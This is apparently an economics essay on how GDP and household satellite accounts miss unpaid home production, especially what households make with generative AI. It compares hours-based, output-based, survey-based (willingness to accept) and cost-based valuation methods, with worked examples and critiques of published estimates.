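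The newest official estimates come from BEA. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, put household production at 16 percent of "extended GDP" in 2024, down from 18 percent in 2003. Extended GDP includes household production, so the 2024 figure equals about 19 percent of ordinary GDP, or $5.6 trillion. Cooking made up 24 percent of household production, housework 19 percent, and household management and gardening together 18 percent. Transport, childcare, shopping and adult care made up the rest.

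Household production was a larger share of extended consumption, at 30 percent, partly because households make these services only for their own consumption, while GDP also includes investment and government services. The consumption measure also includes materials, so that a home-cooked meal is comparable with a restaurant meal, whose price covers the ingredients. In 2024, American home cooking added $1,370 billion of value and used $1,480 billion of groceries, for a total of about $2,850 billion.

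Other official estimates for the same year go higher. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Finally Measured Your Unpaid Labor* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a range of $5.6 trillion to $7.4 trillion.

### Counting miles and wash-loads

British statisticians value most household services by what households produce and not by how long it takes them. This is the output method:

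value added = units of service × market price − goods used up

The Office for National Statistics values transport by combining the miles people travel with taxi prices. For laundry it counts wash-loads, and for meals it uses the weight of food that households buy. For childcare it multiplies the hours children spend outside schools, nurseries and other formal care by what a childminder charges. It still uses hours and wages for cleaning, gardening and home repairs.

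The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a parent drives a child ten miles in 20 minutes and uses £1.50 of fuel. If a taxi would charge £30, the output method values the trip at £28.50. Valuing the parent's time at a wage of £15 an hour gives £5.

This probably helps explain why the British estimates are so large. The Office for National Statistics' *Household Satellite Account, UK*, published in November 2026, values unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52 percent of GDP, and provisionally at £1.6 trillion in 2025. Transport was the largest service, at £458 billion, or about 30 percent of the total, compared with 16 percent in the American account. British households are unlikely to do nearly three times as much unpaid work as American ones, relative to the size of the economy.

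The estimate also depends on the rules for which goods count as used up. A year earlier, the Office for National Statistics had valued household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, or 61 percent of GDP. It has since changed those rules, which lowers its estimates back to 2005. Under the old rules, the ratio had stayed close to 60 percent for a decade, apart from a jump during the pandemic, so most of the drop to 52 percent probably comes from the rule change.

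Counting output also has weaknesses, because the units can be crude. The estimated value of home-cooked meals fell from a peak of 8.1 percent of British GDP during the pandemic to 4.4 percent in 2024. The Office for National Statistics attributes this largely to households consuming fewer calories. A household that cooked better dinners from the same weight of food would probably not raise the estimate.

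### When AI halves the hours

Suppose a household spends ten hours preparing its tax return, and a tax preparer would charge $250 for the same job. At $25 an hour, the household's time is also worth $250. The next year a chatbot cuts the work to five hours, and the return is just as accurate.

| Method | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours × wage | 10 × $25 = $250 | 5 × $25 = $125 |
| Hours × wage × productivity factor | 10 × $25 × 1 = $250 | 5 × $25 × 2 = $250 |
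| Output × market price | 1 × $250 = $250 | 1 × $250 = $250 |

The household completes the same tax return in five fewer hours, but multiplying hours by a wage makes its output appear to fall by half. The productivity factor in the table is the National Academies panel's *b*, which compares a householder's speed with a specialist's. The factor corrects this error only if someone remeasures it whenever the tools improve.

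The specialist may use AI too. If the tax preparer also works twice as fast for the same wage, *b* stays at 1 and the estimate drops to $125. That is defensible in current prices if competition also pushes the preparer's fee down to $125. But the household still has one finished return, so the quantity hasn't changed. To show that, an hours-based account would need a price index for tax returns that fell by half, and the Office for National Statistics notes that such deflators are not readily available for unpaid household services. The office tracks the volume of these services by counting units, which would handle this case correctly.

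The hours-based total also depends on what the household does with the five hours it has saved:

- If its members watch television, recorded household output stays at $125, because leisure isn't production.
- If they use the chatbot for another job that would also have taken ten hours, recorded output returns to $250. That is the same as before AI, although the household now produces $500 worth of services.
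- If they do five hours of paid work at $40 an hour, GDP rises by $200 and recorded household output falls by $125. The broader total rises by only $75, although the household has given up nothing it used to produce.

Dishwashers and microwaves cause the same problem, but the equipment term partly offsets it. A household that buys a dishwasher spends fewer hours washing up, while the services of its equipment increase. The American account has no such offset for AI. Bridgman leaves personal computers out of household equipment because people also use them for leisure, and a free chatbot has no purchase price to include. The account also excludes paid AI subscriptions from materials, which cover only food, fuel and household supplies.

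Better tools may already have distorted the long-run figures. Americans averaged 7.5 hours a week cooking in 1965 and 4.2 in 2010, according to Bridgman and colleagues. Some of that work moved to restaurants and food factories, which is a real decline in home production. But some of the fall presumably came from appliances that let people make a similar dinner in less time, and time diaries alone can't show how much each change contributed.

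In Bridgman's tables, household management and gardening had a value added of $989 billion in 2024, nearly all of it labor. If AI cut the hours people spend on this work by a tenth, recorded household output would fall by close to $100 billion, even if people still got every job done.

### Would a time diary count app-building as work?

A statistician would have to count the five hours spent making the budgeting app as work before valuing them. The American account covers seven services, and making software isn't one of them. The time might go under household management, because the app organizes the family's money. But if the maker told the interviewer only that they had spent the afternoon on the computer, the time could easily be recorded as leisure. The SNA has a similar presumption that unpaid creators of videos and open-source software are enjoying a hobby.

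There is little evidence on this. Blank and colleagues tried to match what people do on websites with activities from the American Time Use Survey. The results mostly agreed with their own sorting of websites into leisure and productive use, but they found no good match in the survey for many website activities. They didn't test how survey staff would classify an app-building session, but the poor fit suggests that the diary categories describe digital work badly.

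AI also lets work get done while the person does something else. Someone can ask a coding agent for an app, watch a film while it works and test the result afterward. A diary would show a few minutes at the computer and two hours of film. Britain's Office for National Statistics already counts a similar case, trips in self-driving cars, as unpaid transport because somebody has to supervise the car. Valued by the mile, such a trip is worth as much as one the person drove. But the British account has no category for software, household paperwork or travel planning, so it would miss most of what people make with chatbots.

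Even if a diary recorded the five hours, it would miss the app's later use. If the app saves its maker an hour of bookkeeping a month, and the account values that hour at $12, recorded household output falls by $144 a year, and it would fall further if the app saved more time.

### How much people use AI at home

Personal use of AI is at least as common as use at work. Blank and colleagues cite an American survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming from the second half of 2024, in which about 34 percent of respondents had used generative AI outside work and about 26 percent of employed respondents had used it in their jobs. They also cite a 2026 report in which OpenAI found that 69 percent of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

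These figures don't measure home production. A non-work message may be a request for a joke, an answer to a homework question or a draft letter to the landlord, and only the letter clearly replaces something a person could pay for. In a February 2024 Pew survey, 17 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment, and the same share had used it to learn something new. OpenAI's percentage also covers only its consumer product, not the accounts companies buy for their staff.

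### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

The browsing study by Blank and colleagues, described earlier, provides the most direct evidence on what AI does to household time. Its records come from Comscore, which gives households free software and other rewards for letting it track their browsing. The data cover home computers in more than 200,000 American households, and the main comparisons use 42,886 of them.

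The researchers had a language model sort about 160,000 websites by their main use. It classified Google, Amazon and the online course platform Instructure as productive, Facebook, Instagram and Twitch as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. The researchers counted education, job search and looking after one's own health as productive, so their category is much broader than the list of services in the American satellite account.

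Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, even though ChatGPT didn't cause the extra browsing. To avoid counting such changes as effects of ChatGPT, the researchers used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect the outcome.

Their instrument was each household's exposure to ChatGPT, measured from the household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used a language model to list five main activities for each website and identify those ChatGPT could help with. Exposure was the share of a household's browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five. Wikipedia, the job site Indeed and the tax software company Intuit met that threshold, while Netflix and Facebook had no activities ChatGPT could help with. The researchers then compared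 households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area.

When exposure rose by one unit on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a household had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024 rose by 1.9 percentage points. Its leisure browsing grew by about 2.9 percent more between 2022 and 2024. If ChatGPT is the only link between exposure and that extra browsing, all of it must come from the extra adopters:

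effect of adoption on leisure browsing = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The result is in natural logarithms and means that adopters' leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its previous level. Their total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its previous level, and the share of time on leisure sites increased by 31 percentage points. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, hardly changed.

Dividing by 0.019 is the same as multiplying by about 50, so a very small difference in leisure browsing that had another cause would look like a large effect of ChatGPT. In the study's favor, more exposed households did not show different browsing trends in the year before ChatGPT came out. The finding that productive time stayed the same is also uncertain, because the reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly a third of the previous level to nearly three times it.

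The researchers have better evidence about what people were doing when they used ChatGPT. In the half-hour periods when a household visited it, 80 percent of browsing time was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used ChatGPT. Google, Instructure, Indeed and the code-sharing site GitHub were unusually common in those periods. So were many education sites, which suggests that much of the use was schoolwork. The American satellite account wouldn't include schoolwork, however efficient it became.

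### From browsing time to productivity

Browsing records show how long people spent on a task but not how much they got done. To estimate how much they got done, Blank and colleagues use a model of how a household divides its online time between chores and leisure. Chores have quickly diminishing returns, since paying the same bill twice is of little use. When people have more time online, they spend most of the extra time on leisure, and when chores become faster, they spend less time on them.

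The researchers used rainfall to measure how people normally divide extra time, because wet weather keeps them indoors and raises their browsing for reasons unrelated to their chores. When total browsing rose by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent. Productive time therefore normally grows by about 0.68 percent for each 1 percent increase in leisure time.

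The calculation then runs as follows, with changes in log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm):

1. Adoption of ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by 151 log points.
2. If chores had not become faster, productive browsing should have risen by 0.68 × 151, or about 102 log points.
3. It actually rose by about 1 log point.
4. The model attributes the missing 101 log points to greater efficiency, which converts to a gain of about 176 percent.

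This is the top of the 76 to 176 percent range. The bottom comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made online leisure more efficient, by half as much as it did chores. Other assumptions the researchers tried give figures as low as 1 percent.

Even within the preferred range, the percentages don't say how much faster people did their chores. They are "scaled" gains, which combine the speedup with a measure of how quickly chores run into diminishing returns. At the researchers' preferred setting, the relationship is roughly

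scaled gain = (number of times faster)^0.16 − 1

Solving this for speed implies that people do chores about 32 times as fast at the bottom of the range and 520 times as fast at the top. A chatbot may answer some questions that quickly, but such a speedup isn't credible as an average for everything people do on productive websites. The researchers describe the result as roughly a doubling of efficiency and compare it with gains of 25 to 56 percent in workplace experiments. Those experiments measured speed or output directly, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

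The implausible speeds suggest that something besides faster chores contributed to the rise in leisure browsing. Productive browsing didn't fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced time away from the home computer, which the data don't cover. Some people may have moved entertainment from their phones to their computers, for example, and the model would count part of that change as higher productivity. The model also assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how much people enjoy leisure sites compared with productive ones.

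The lack of phone data also affects the adoption figure. Only 16 percent of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer by the end of 2024, and some of the others were probably using it on phones. The data exclude offline chores too, so the study can't show whether a recipe from a chatbot shortened the time spent cooking. The instrument captures the effect on households that adopted ChatGPT because their earlier browsing suited it, and they probably gained more than most.

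The study is still reasonable evidence that people used ChatGPT mainly alongside productive tasks, and it is consistent with them getting more done in the time they spent. If they did, multiplying hours by a wage would miss the whole gain, because productive hours stayed about the same.

Valuing everyone's hour of household work equally would also give a misleading picture of who gained from AI. Bridgman and colleagues found that rich and poor Americans do similar amounts of household work, so valuing it adds a similar sum to every household's income and makes incomes look more equal. In Blank and colleagues' data, about 20 percent of high-income households had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 13 percent of low-income ones. If AI lets richer households produce more per hour, this method will overstate how far home production narrows the income gap.

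## Measuring AI tools by what users would accept to give them up

Economists can avoid the problems of counting hours by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up an AI tool. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept, or WTA.

### Adding benefits to GDP

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) extend GDP using the payments users would accept to give up a good. Their measure, also called GDP-B (B for benefits), adds consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, from free goods such as Facebook and new goods such as smartphones.

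In *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production* (2019), Paul Schreyer, a statistician at the OECD, compares two ways to count this surplus in GDP. One is to add its dollar value to nominal GDP each year. The other is to adjust the deflator by treating a good that doesn't exist yet as if it had a "reservation price" just high enough that nobody would buy it. Its launch then counts as a price cut from that level to the actual price, which may be zero. The price cut raises real growth only once, while the dollar addition continues for as long as people value the good.

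For the Facebook estimate, researchers offered people real money to leave Facebook for a month and checked whether they stayed away, so lying about their price could only lose participants money or a month of Facebook. The median user wanted $42.17, or about $506 a year, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that including Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that smartphone improvements add about 0.63 points.

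### From one question to $172 billion

In April 2026, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and elsewhere published an estimate for generative AI. They recruited 2,000 American users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,908 responses after checking their quality. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum chosen at random: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

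Each person saw only one offer and answered yes or no. If someone refused $20, the researchers knew only that this person wanted more than $20. But roughly 270 people saw each amount, so the researchers could see how the share who accepted grew with the offer. They fitted a logit curve to the answers:

share who accept $*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here α sets the general level of acceptance and β sets how fast acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA, the offer that half of users would accept, was $11.48 in March 2026.

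The average WTA is the area under the curve that shows, for each possible offer, the share of users who would refuse it and keep their AI tools. Suppose there are only two users, one who would accept at least $10 and one who would accept at least $30. Both refuse offers below $10, and half of them refuse offers between $10 and $30. The area is $10 × 100% plus $20 × 50%, or $20, which is the average of $10 and $30.

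For the real survey, the researchers stopped adding at $500, their highest offer, and got a mean of $124.50. They took the number of users from a separate survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which 56 percent of adults used generative AI, and applied that share to Americans aged 18 to 64:

$124.50 a month × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

They ran the same survey in July 2025 and again in July 2026. The latest result is on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page.

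| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 | Slightly lower than in March |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million | Higher than in March |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase up to March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher valuations and $19 billion from new users. The remaining $5 billion or so came from the two together, since the new users also had higher valuations. After March, all the growth came from new users.

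The researchers compare these totals with the AI companies' estimated worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025 and conclude that users get most of the benefit.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The mean payment users wanted in March 2026 was almost 11 times the median. If every user had wanted the median payment, the annual total would have been only $16 billion. Most of the estimated surplus therefore comes from a minority of users who want large payments. On the fitted curve, more than a quarter of users would give up AI for a month for $1.

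The median has also grown quickly, though the April paper gives two figures for July 2025, $3.39 in the table of results and $2.27 in part of the text. By March 2026, the median had more than tripled from the first figure, or risen fivefold from the second. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was 52 cents. The $172 billion figure doesn't depend on any of these medians.

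The estimate depends heavily on the $500 cap. The published mean and median together imply that β is about 0.41, which is enough to redraw the curve with a different cap.

| Highest payment counted | Mean WTA per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | About $64 | About $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | About $200 | About $280 billion |

Without a cap, the mean would be infinite, because when β is below 1 the share of people refusing falls too slowly as offers rise for the area under the curve to be finite. Nobody's valuation is infinite, so the curve must be wrong for very large offers, where the survey has no data.

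The researchers call the cap conservative because 12 percent of people refused even $500. Some of them surely would have wanted more. But the redrawn curve has 17 to 18 percent refusing $500, so it may overstate valuations near the top of the range. The true mean could be higher or lower than $124.50, and the answers to seven offers aren't enough to determine which.

### How far to trust the answers

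Unlike the Facebook participants, the people in the AI survey didn't get the money or lose their access. Someone who turns down an imaginary $50 might accept a real $50. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the bias is probably similar in each wave, so changes over time are more reliable than the totals. That seems fair for the large rise between 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't justify adding $172 billion to GDP.

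The researchers matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who answer online surveys for money may use AI more heavily than others do. Taking the number of users from another survey corrects for how many people use AI but not for how much they use it. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of WTA. Regular users, who made up 44 percent of the sample, had a median WTA $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users. If Prolific has too many regular users, a mean calculated from its members is too high for the other 115 million users.

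A larger problem for measuring home production is that the question covered all of respondents' AI tools, and 49 percent of respondents used AI for their jobs. Suppose a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month by using a chatbot. The translator would want at least $300 to give it up, but GDP already includes those earnings, so adding the $300 to GDP as surplus would count it twice. The researchers found that the median amount people would accept to give up their AI tools was about $9 higher among those who used AI for work, after allowing for other differences. They didn't ask how much people would want for giving up only their private use, which an estimate of home production would need.

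Other biases make the total too low. It leaves out users aged 65 and over, and people may forget about AI that companies have built into search engines and other products.

### Giving up the chatbot but keeping the app

Even perfect answers would measure the value of having access to AI, not the value of what people have already made with it. A month after replacing a $120-a-year budgeting subscription with a home-made app, a person may have no other plans for the chatbot and be willing to give up the chatbot for $1. Their app still runs on their laptop and saves them $10 a month, but their answer doesn't include that saving.

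Asking earlier wouldn't help much. If the researchers had asked this person the day before work on the app began, a month without the chatbot would only have delayed the app. The person would have wanted about $10 to cover one more month of the subscription, even though the app could save them about $337 over three years. The researchers note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a whole year. The difference could be large for someone who builds things that last.

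The method suits services that people use straight away. In the earlier tax example, a chatbot saved a household five hours worth $125. A household about to file its return would want roughly $125 to give up the chatbot that month, which matches the gain. But it files only once a year, so multiplying that figure by 12 would overstate the yearly gain as $1,500. The error would cancel out if the researchers surveyed people every month, but they surveyed in March and July, and the March question covered a period just before the April deadline for American tax returns. Tax returns and schoolwork might help explain why valuations dipped by July 2026, though that is a guess.

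The survey also can't separate people who make software from everyone else. About 40 percent of respondents used AI for "technical help", and they were less willing than others to give up AI. But that category includes math and data analysis as well as programming, and many of these people were probably using AI for work.

### Who produces the value?

National accountants have a more basic objection, because GDP leaves out consumer surplus by design. Schreyer argues that adding up surplus over everything people consume would make any comparison with GDP "meaningless". If a statistician added surplus for chatbots but not for tap water, which families would pay a lot to keep, chatbots would look far more important than water. The Stanford lab now also asks about some everyday products, which at least allows the surplus from AI tools to be compared with the surplus from those products.

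Schreyer still takes the surveys seriously. He asks why Facebook, which earned about $25 in advertising per user in 2017, didn't charge its users if they valued it at about $500 a year, as they apparently did. He considers it unlikely that Facebook was ignoring profit and implausible that the survey figures were vastly overstated. He argues that the $500 is the value of the entertainment and contact with friends that users produce themselves, by combining their own time and computers with Facebook's free network.

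On this view, the survey answer is the value of a household's output. Household satellite accounts calculate this value from hours, a wage and the services of equipment, but Schreyer starts with the value and works backward to the wage. For 2017, he starts with $506 per user and subtracts about $7 for the use of a computer. That leaves $499 for 243 hours on Facebook, or a wage of $2.05 an hour. Multiplying $506 by 200 million American users gives a total of about $101 billion.

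He then adds this output to GDP and estimates how fast the broader total grew from 2004 to 2017. It grew somewhere between 0.04 percentage points a year slower than GDP and about 0.2 points faster, depending on how much Facebook improves for each user when others join. Schreyer had no data on that effect, so he tried several assumptions.

Despite this work, he advises against including the result in GDP. Using Facebook for fun fails Margaret Reid's test because you can't hire someone to enjoy it for you, and it would be odd to count it before cooking and childcare. He also worries about trust, since many people already suspect that official figures understate inflation and might not welcome being told that the leisure they produce for themselves makes them richer than they think.

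Schreyer's idea fits AI better than it fits Facebook. A person who builds an app or prepares a tax return with a chatbot is doing work they could pay someone else to do. The household is clearly the producer, using the chatbot as a tool.

But the survey answer differs from the value of what the household produces. Suppose the chatbot had disappeared for good before the person built the budgeting app. In the first year they would have lost an app worth $120 but kept five hours worth $60, so $60 would have been enough to compensate them, even though the household's output is $120. Schreyer treats the $506 as including the value of people's time, yet someone who leaves Facebook can use that time for something else. This may be one reason his implied wage is so low. He treats the $506 as a lower bound because $2.05 an hour is below any market wage.

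### Valuing free services at cost

BEA's economists have tried a method that stays much closer to GDP. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter. A television viewer gets a program in exchange for watching the commercials. A user of a free chatbot gets answers in exchange for being an audience for the paid version, so the free version counts as marketing. The content is valued at what it costs to provide, regardless of how much people enjoy it.

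Suppose an AI company spends $10 a year providing free answers to a household and $5 providing them to a plumbing company. The barter method counts the $10 as household consumption, which raises GDP, and the $5 as an intermediate input, which leaves GDP unchanged. If the answers that went into the budgeting app cost the AI company $1 to provide, GDP would rise by $1 but still leave out the app itself.

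Nakamura and colleagues estimate that American businesses spent $1,489 billion in 2025 on advertising and marketing that support free content, from television to company websites. Only part of that pays for content that households use. Counting that part in GDP raises real growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. They think AI is the likely reason for the increase.

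Most of the effect comes from prices. Over the ten years to 2025, free content added 0.03 percentage points a year to nominal growth but 0.15 points to real growth. For AI content, the economists use a price index that falls 41 percent a year relative to other prices from 2022 to 2025, so the same spending buys about five times as much content in 2025 as in 2022. To build this index, they average a price index for cloud computing with one based on the size of AI training datasets, which have doubled every eight months. However, a model trained on twice as much data isn't necessarily twice as useful. The economists describe their results as preliminary and dependent on strong assumptions about prices.

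Nakamura and colleagues also value what amateurs post online, at $407 billion in 2025. They classify it as household production and keep it out of their adjusted GDP. The estimate depends almost entirely on the value assigned to an hour. Americans spent an estimated 76 billion hours on such content in 2016, worth $2.5 trillion at a programmer's wage but $113 billion at $1.48 an hour, the value of the programs that television viewers get for each hour of commercials. Nakamura and colleagues prefer a rate not far above the television one, based on a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which found that students with early access earned about 1 percent more a decade later. The $407 billion doesn't include apps that their makers never post online.

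### Are free chatbots already in GDP?

The experts who saw no need to change GDP for free digital products reasoned that GDP already includes them indirectly. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky explain that free products are usually part of a bundle. A company may sell printers cheaply and recover the money on ink, and total sales of printers and ink still measure what the company produces. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, applies this reasoning to "freemium" products, whose free version attracts customers to a paid one. The price of the paid version covers the cost of both, so GDP includes the free version.

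Reinsdorf and Ribarsky reason that if GDP were missing much of a company's output, the company's recorded output would tend to be less than its costs, and its operating surplus would be negative. They find it reassuring that companies with free products usually have a positive surplus.

Suppose two chatbot companies serve the same number of people equally well. Each spends $50 million on computing from a domestic supplier and $50 million on wages. One has enough subscribers to cover its costs, while the other depends on money from investors.

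| | Funded by subscribers | Funded partly by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions sold to households | $120 million | $60 million |
| Computing bought | $50 million | $50 million |
| Value added | $70 million | $10 million |
| Wages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Operating surplus | $20 million | −$40 million |

The SNA's reasoning works for the first company, whose subscribers' fees cover the cost of serving everyone. The second company's service costs $100 million to provide, but GDP includes only the $60 million that subscribers pay. Investors cover the other $40 million, which GDP doesn't count because it isn't payment for a good or service.

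Reinsdorf and Ribarsky accept that the accounts understate a supplier's output during "periods of rapid growth", when people are using the free product but haven't yet bought the one that pays for it. They expect the effect on GDP to be negligible because the high profits of mature platforms should offset the losses of young ones. That is reasonable when young platforms are small and arrive at different times, but less convincing for a technology that most of the country took up at once. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025, according to figures the Stanford researchers cite.

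GDP will include the missing $40 million late if the second company eventually raises its prices and earns unusually large profits, but will never include it if the company goes bankrupt first.

A company's reported losses don't measure how much output GDP misses, though. If the second company also spent $100 million training a new model, and its accountants treated that as an ordinary expense, it would report a loss of $140 million. The national accounts would count the model as investment and add $100 million to the company's output, so its operating surplus would stay at −$40 million. Only the $40 million shortfall on serving users is evidence of free output that GDP has missed.

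The barter method would add the full cost of households' free use for both companies, even though the first company's subscribers have already paid for it. According to the United Nations draft, this would be double counting if the result were called GDP. Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the attention and data that users provide as a new product, which the household makes and trades for the content. The SNA, however, doesn't count providing data as production. For separate accounts that show the value of free platforms, its preferred measure is cost rather than users' own valuations, because cost is easier to measure and consistent with how accountants value data.

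The drafters also considered free digital products. They write that these products often let households do things that once required buying goods and services, as the budgeting app does. If a free product directly replaces one that people used to buy, the drafters treat the change as a fall in prices. They leave out less direct gains because, they argue, statisticians would need assumptions so hard to justify that others might not be able to reproduce the results. The AI survey gives some support to that worry, since raising the cap from $200 to $1,000 triples the total even though the answers stay the same.

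## How large the omission is beside GDP and productivity growth

GDP leaves out what people make for themselves with AI, but it may still give a roughly accurate picture of growth. Economists had a similar argument a decade ago, when American productivity growth slowed while smartphones and free online services were spreading.

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015. Some economists suspected that much of this slowdown was an illusion, because the statistics missed the value of new digital products.

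### The missing $2.7 trillion

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, began by working out how much output the statistics would have to be missing. Across the whole economy, productivity growth after 2004 was lower by about 0.324 percentage points a quarter. Over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015, that shortfall compounds:

1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15

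Without the slowdown, GDP would have been about 15 percent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the average American would need to be getting $8,400 a year more in unrecorded value than in 2004. By August 2016, Syverson had updated the $2.7 trillion figure to about $3 trillion.

Syverson compared the $2.7 trillion with published estimates of what people gain from the internet, scaled up to 2015. Four estimates based on demand for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion. A fifth method, from Goolsbee and Klenow, also counted the value of people's time. Syverson made generous assumptions, crediting everyone with 10.8 hours of leisure a day at $21.90 an hour:

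($42,100 of income + $86,300 of leisure) × 3% ≈ $3,850 per person

For people with broadband at home, the estimate was $842 billion after subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004. Even that was less than a third of the missing output.

Other countries' figures also count against the mismeasurement explanation. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries Syverson examined, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband.

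In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) tried to correct the productivity figures. They agreed that official price indexes understated improvements in computers and software. But the United States made more of its own computer equipment before 2004, so correcting the indexes raised measured growth more in that earlier period. Together with a broader measure of investment in things like research and training, these corrections made the slowdown about 0.3 percentage points larger. Adjustments for better internet service, online shopping, globalization and fracking offset only about 0.2 points of that.

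Byrne and colleagues left out most of the value of free online services because, they argued, households produce it with their own time, so it isn't part of business productivity. They put tax software in the same category, because it lets people do work they used to pay tax preparers for. They cited an estimate of this value by Brynjolfsson and Oh, based on the time people spend online, that would add about 0.3 points a year to business output growth. That would account for only a small part of the slowdown of more than 1.75 points in business productivity growth.

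These studies make a strong case that mismeasurement didn't cause the productivity slowdown. They are weaker evidence of how large home production is, because Byrne and colleagues set it aside and Syverson captured it only through estimates of the internet's value.

### Whether small shifts add up

*Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy*, by Ahmad and Schreyer (2016), defends GDP on different grounds. The two OECD statisticians argue that GDP measures production, not welfare, so the concept isn't flawed just because people get more from digital products than they pay. They accept that customers now do some of the work of travel agents and bank tellers. But they say counting this work would require subjective prices and lead to counting cooking, cleaning and decorating too, which would make GDP "almost meaningless" as a guide to economic activity.

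Ahmad and Schreyer also question how much extra work customers have taken on. People who used a travel agent still had to look through the agent's proposals, and people who used a bank branch had to wait in line. Digital tools may have reduced the total time some customers spend. They think the new digital work is probably much smaller than the household services GDP already leaves out, although they don't estimate it. They are more worried about prices, especially whether statisticians can tell a better product from a more expensive one.

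Coyle replies that adjustments could be significant together even if each looks small. In a 2017 presentation, Coyle lists many candidates, including do-it-yourself travel booking, home swaps, open-source software, free educational material and cheap digital substitutes that price indexes leave out. Coyle describes the likely scale of some in words, such as "large" for open-source software and "very large" for amateur videos, but doesn't add them up.

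Such a total would be hard to calculate. Some items overlap, since an estimate of what people gain from their time online already includes some of the value of Wikipedia. Others offset each other, as the corrections by Byrne and colleagues partly did. Coyle's argument is a good reason to measure home production instead of assuming it is negligible, but it isn't evidence that the total is large.

### A large omission can leave growth unchanged

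An omission lowers measured growth only if the omitted part grows faster than the rest of the economy. If a broader total includes both GDP and something GDP leaves out, then approximately

growth of broader total − growth of GDP = *s* × (*h* − *g*)

where *s* is the omitted part's share of the broader total, *h* is its growth rate and *g* is GDP's growth rate. Suppose household production is 16 percent of the broader total, as BEA estimates for 2024. If it and GDP both grow 3 percent, GDP leaves out trillions of dollars but gives the right growth rate. If household production grows 5 percent instead, the broader total grows 0.32 points faster than GDP.

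Leaving out household production has recently made growth look faster. Household production's share of BEA's broader total has fallen from 18 percent in 2003, which means that GDP grew about 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the total. Household production would have had to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year faster to keep up with GDP. At its 2024 size of $5.6 trillion, that is about $39 billion of extra output a year. An account based on hours could miss such an increase.

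Statisticians were missing new products long before 2004. Byrne and colleagues note that VCRs and cell phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent. If errors like this lowered measured growth by half a percentage point both before and after 2004, they would not change the size of the slowdown.

### The AI estimates beside GDP

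American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. If it has grown around 5 percent a year since then, before adjusting for inflation, it is now about $32 trillion. The table compares GDP with the estimates from earlier sections.

| Estimate | Amount | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus from AI, July 2026 | $183 billion | 0.6% |
| Increase in that surplus since July 2025 | $67 billion | 0.2% |
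| Surplus in March 2026, counting payments up to $200 a month | About $89 billion | 0.3% |
| Surplus in March 2026, counting payments up to $1,000 a month | About $280 billion | 0.9% |
| Household inventions missing from GDP, 2017 | $39 billion | 0.2% of 2017 GDP |
| All household production, 2024 | $5.6 trillion | 19% of 2024 GDP |

The yearly increase in the surplus is the most useful figure for judging growth. If the whole surplus belonged in output, the $67 billion increase would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth that year. That is noticeable, but smaller than the 0.3 points a year that Brynjolfsson and Oh's estimate implied for free online services.

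That growth would also be hard to sustain through new users alone. If all Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, instead of the 56 percent assumed in the March estimate, and valued it as much as the average user did then, the surplus would be about $308 billion, or just under 1 percent of GDP. Any growth beyond that would have to come from people valuing the tools more.

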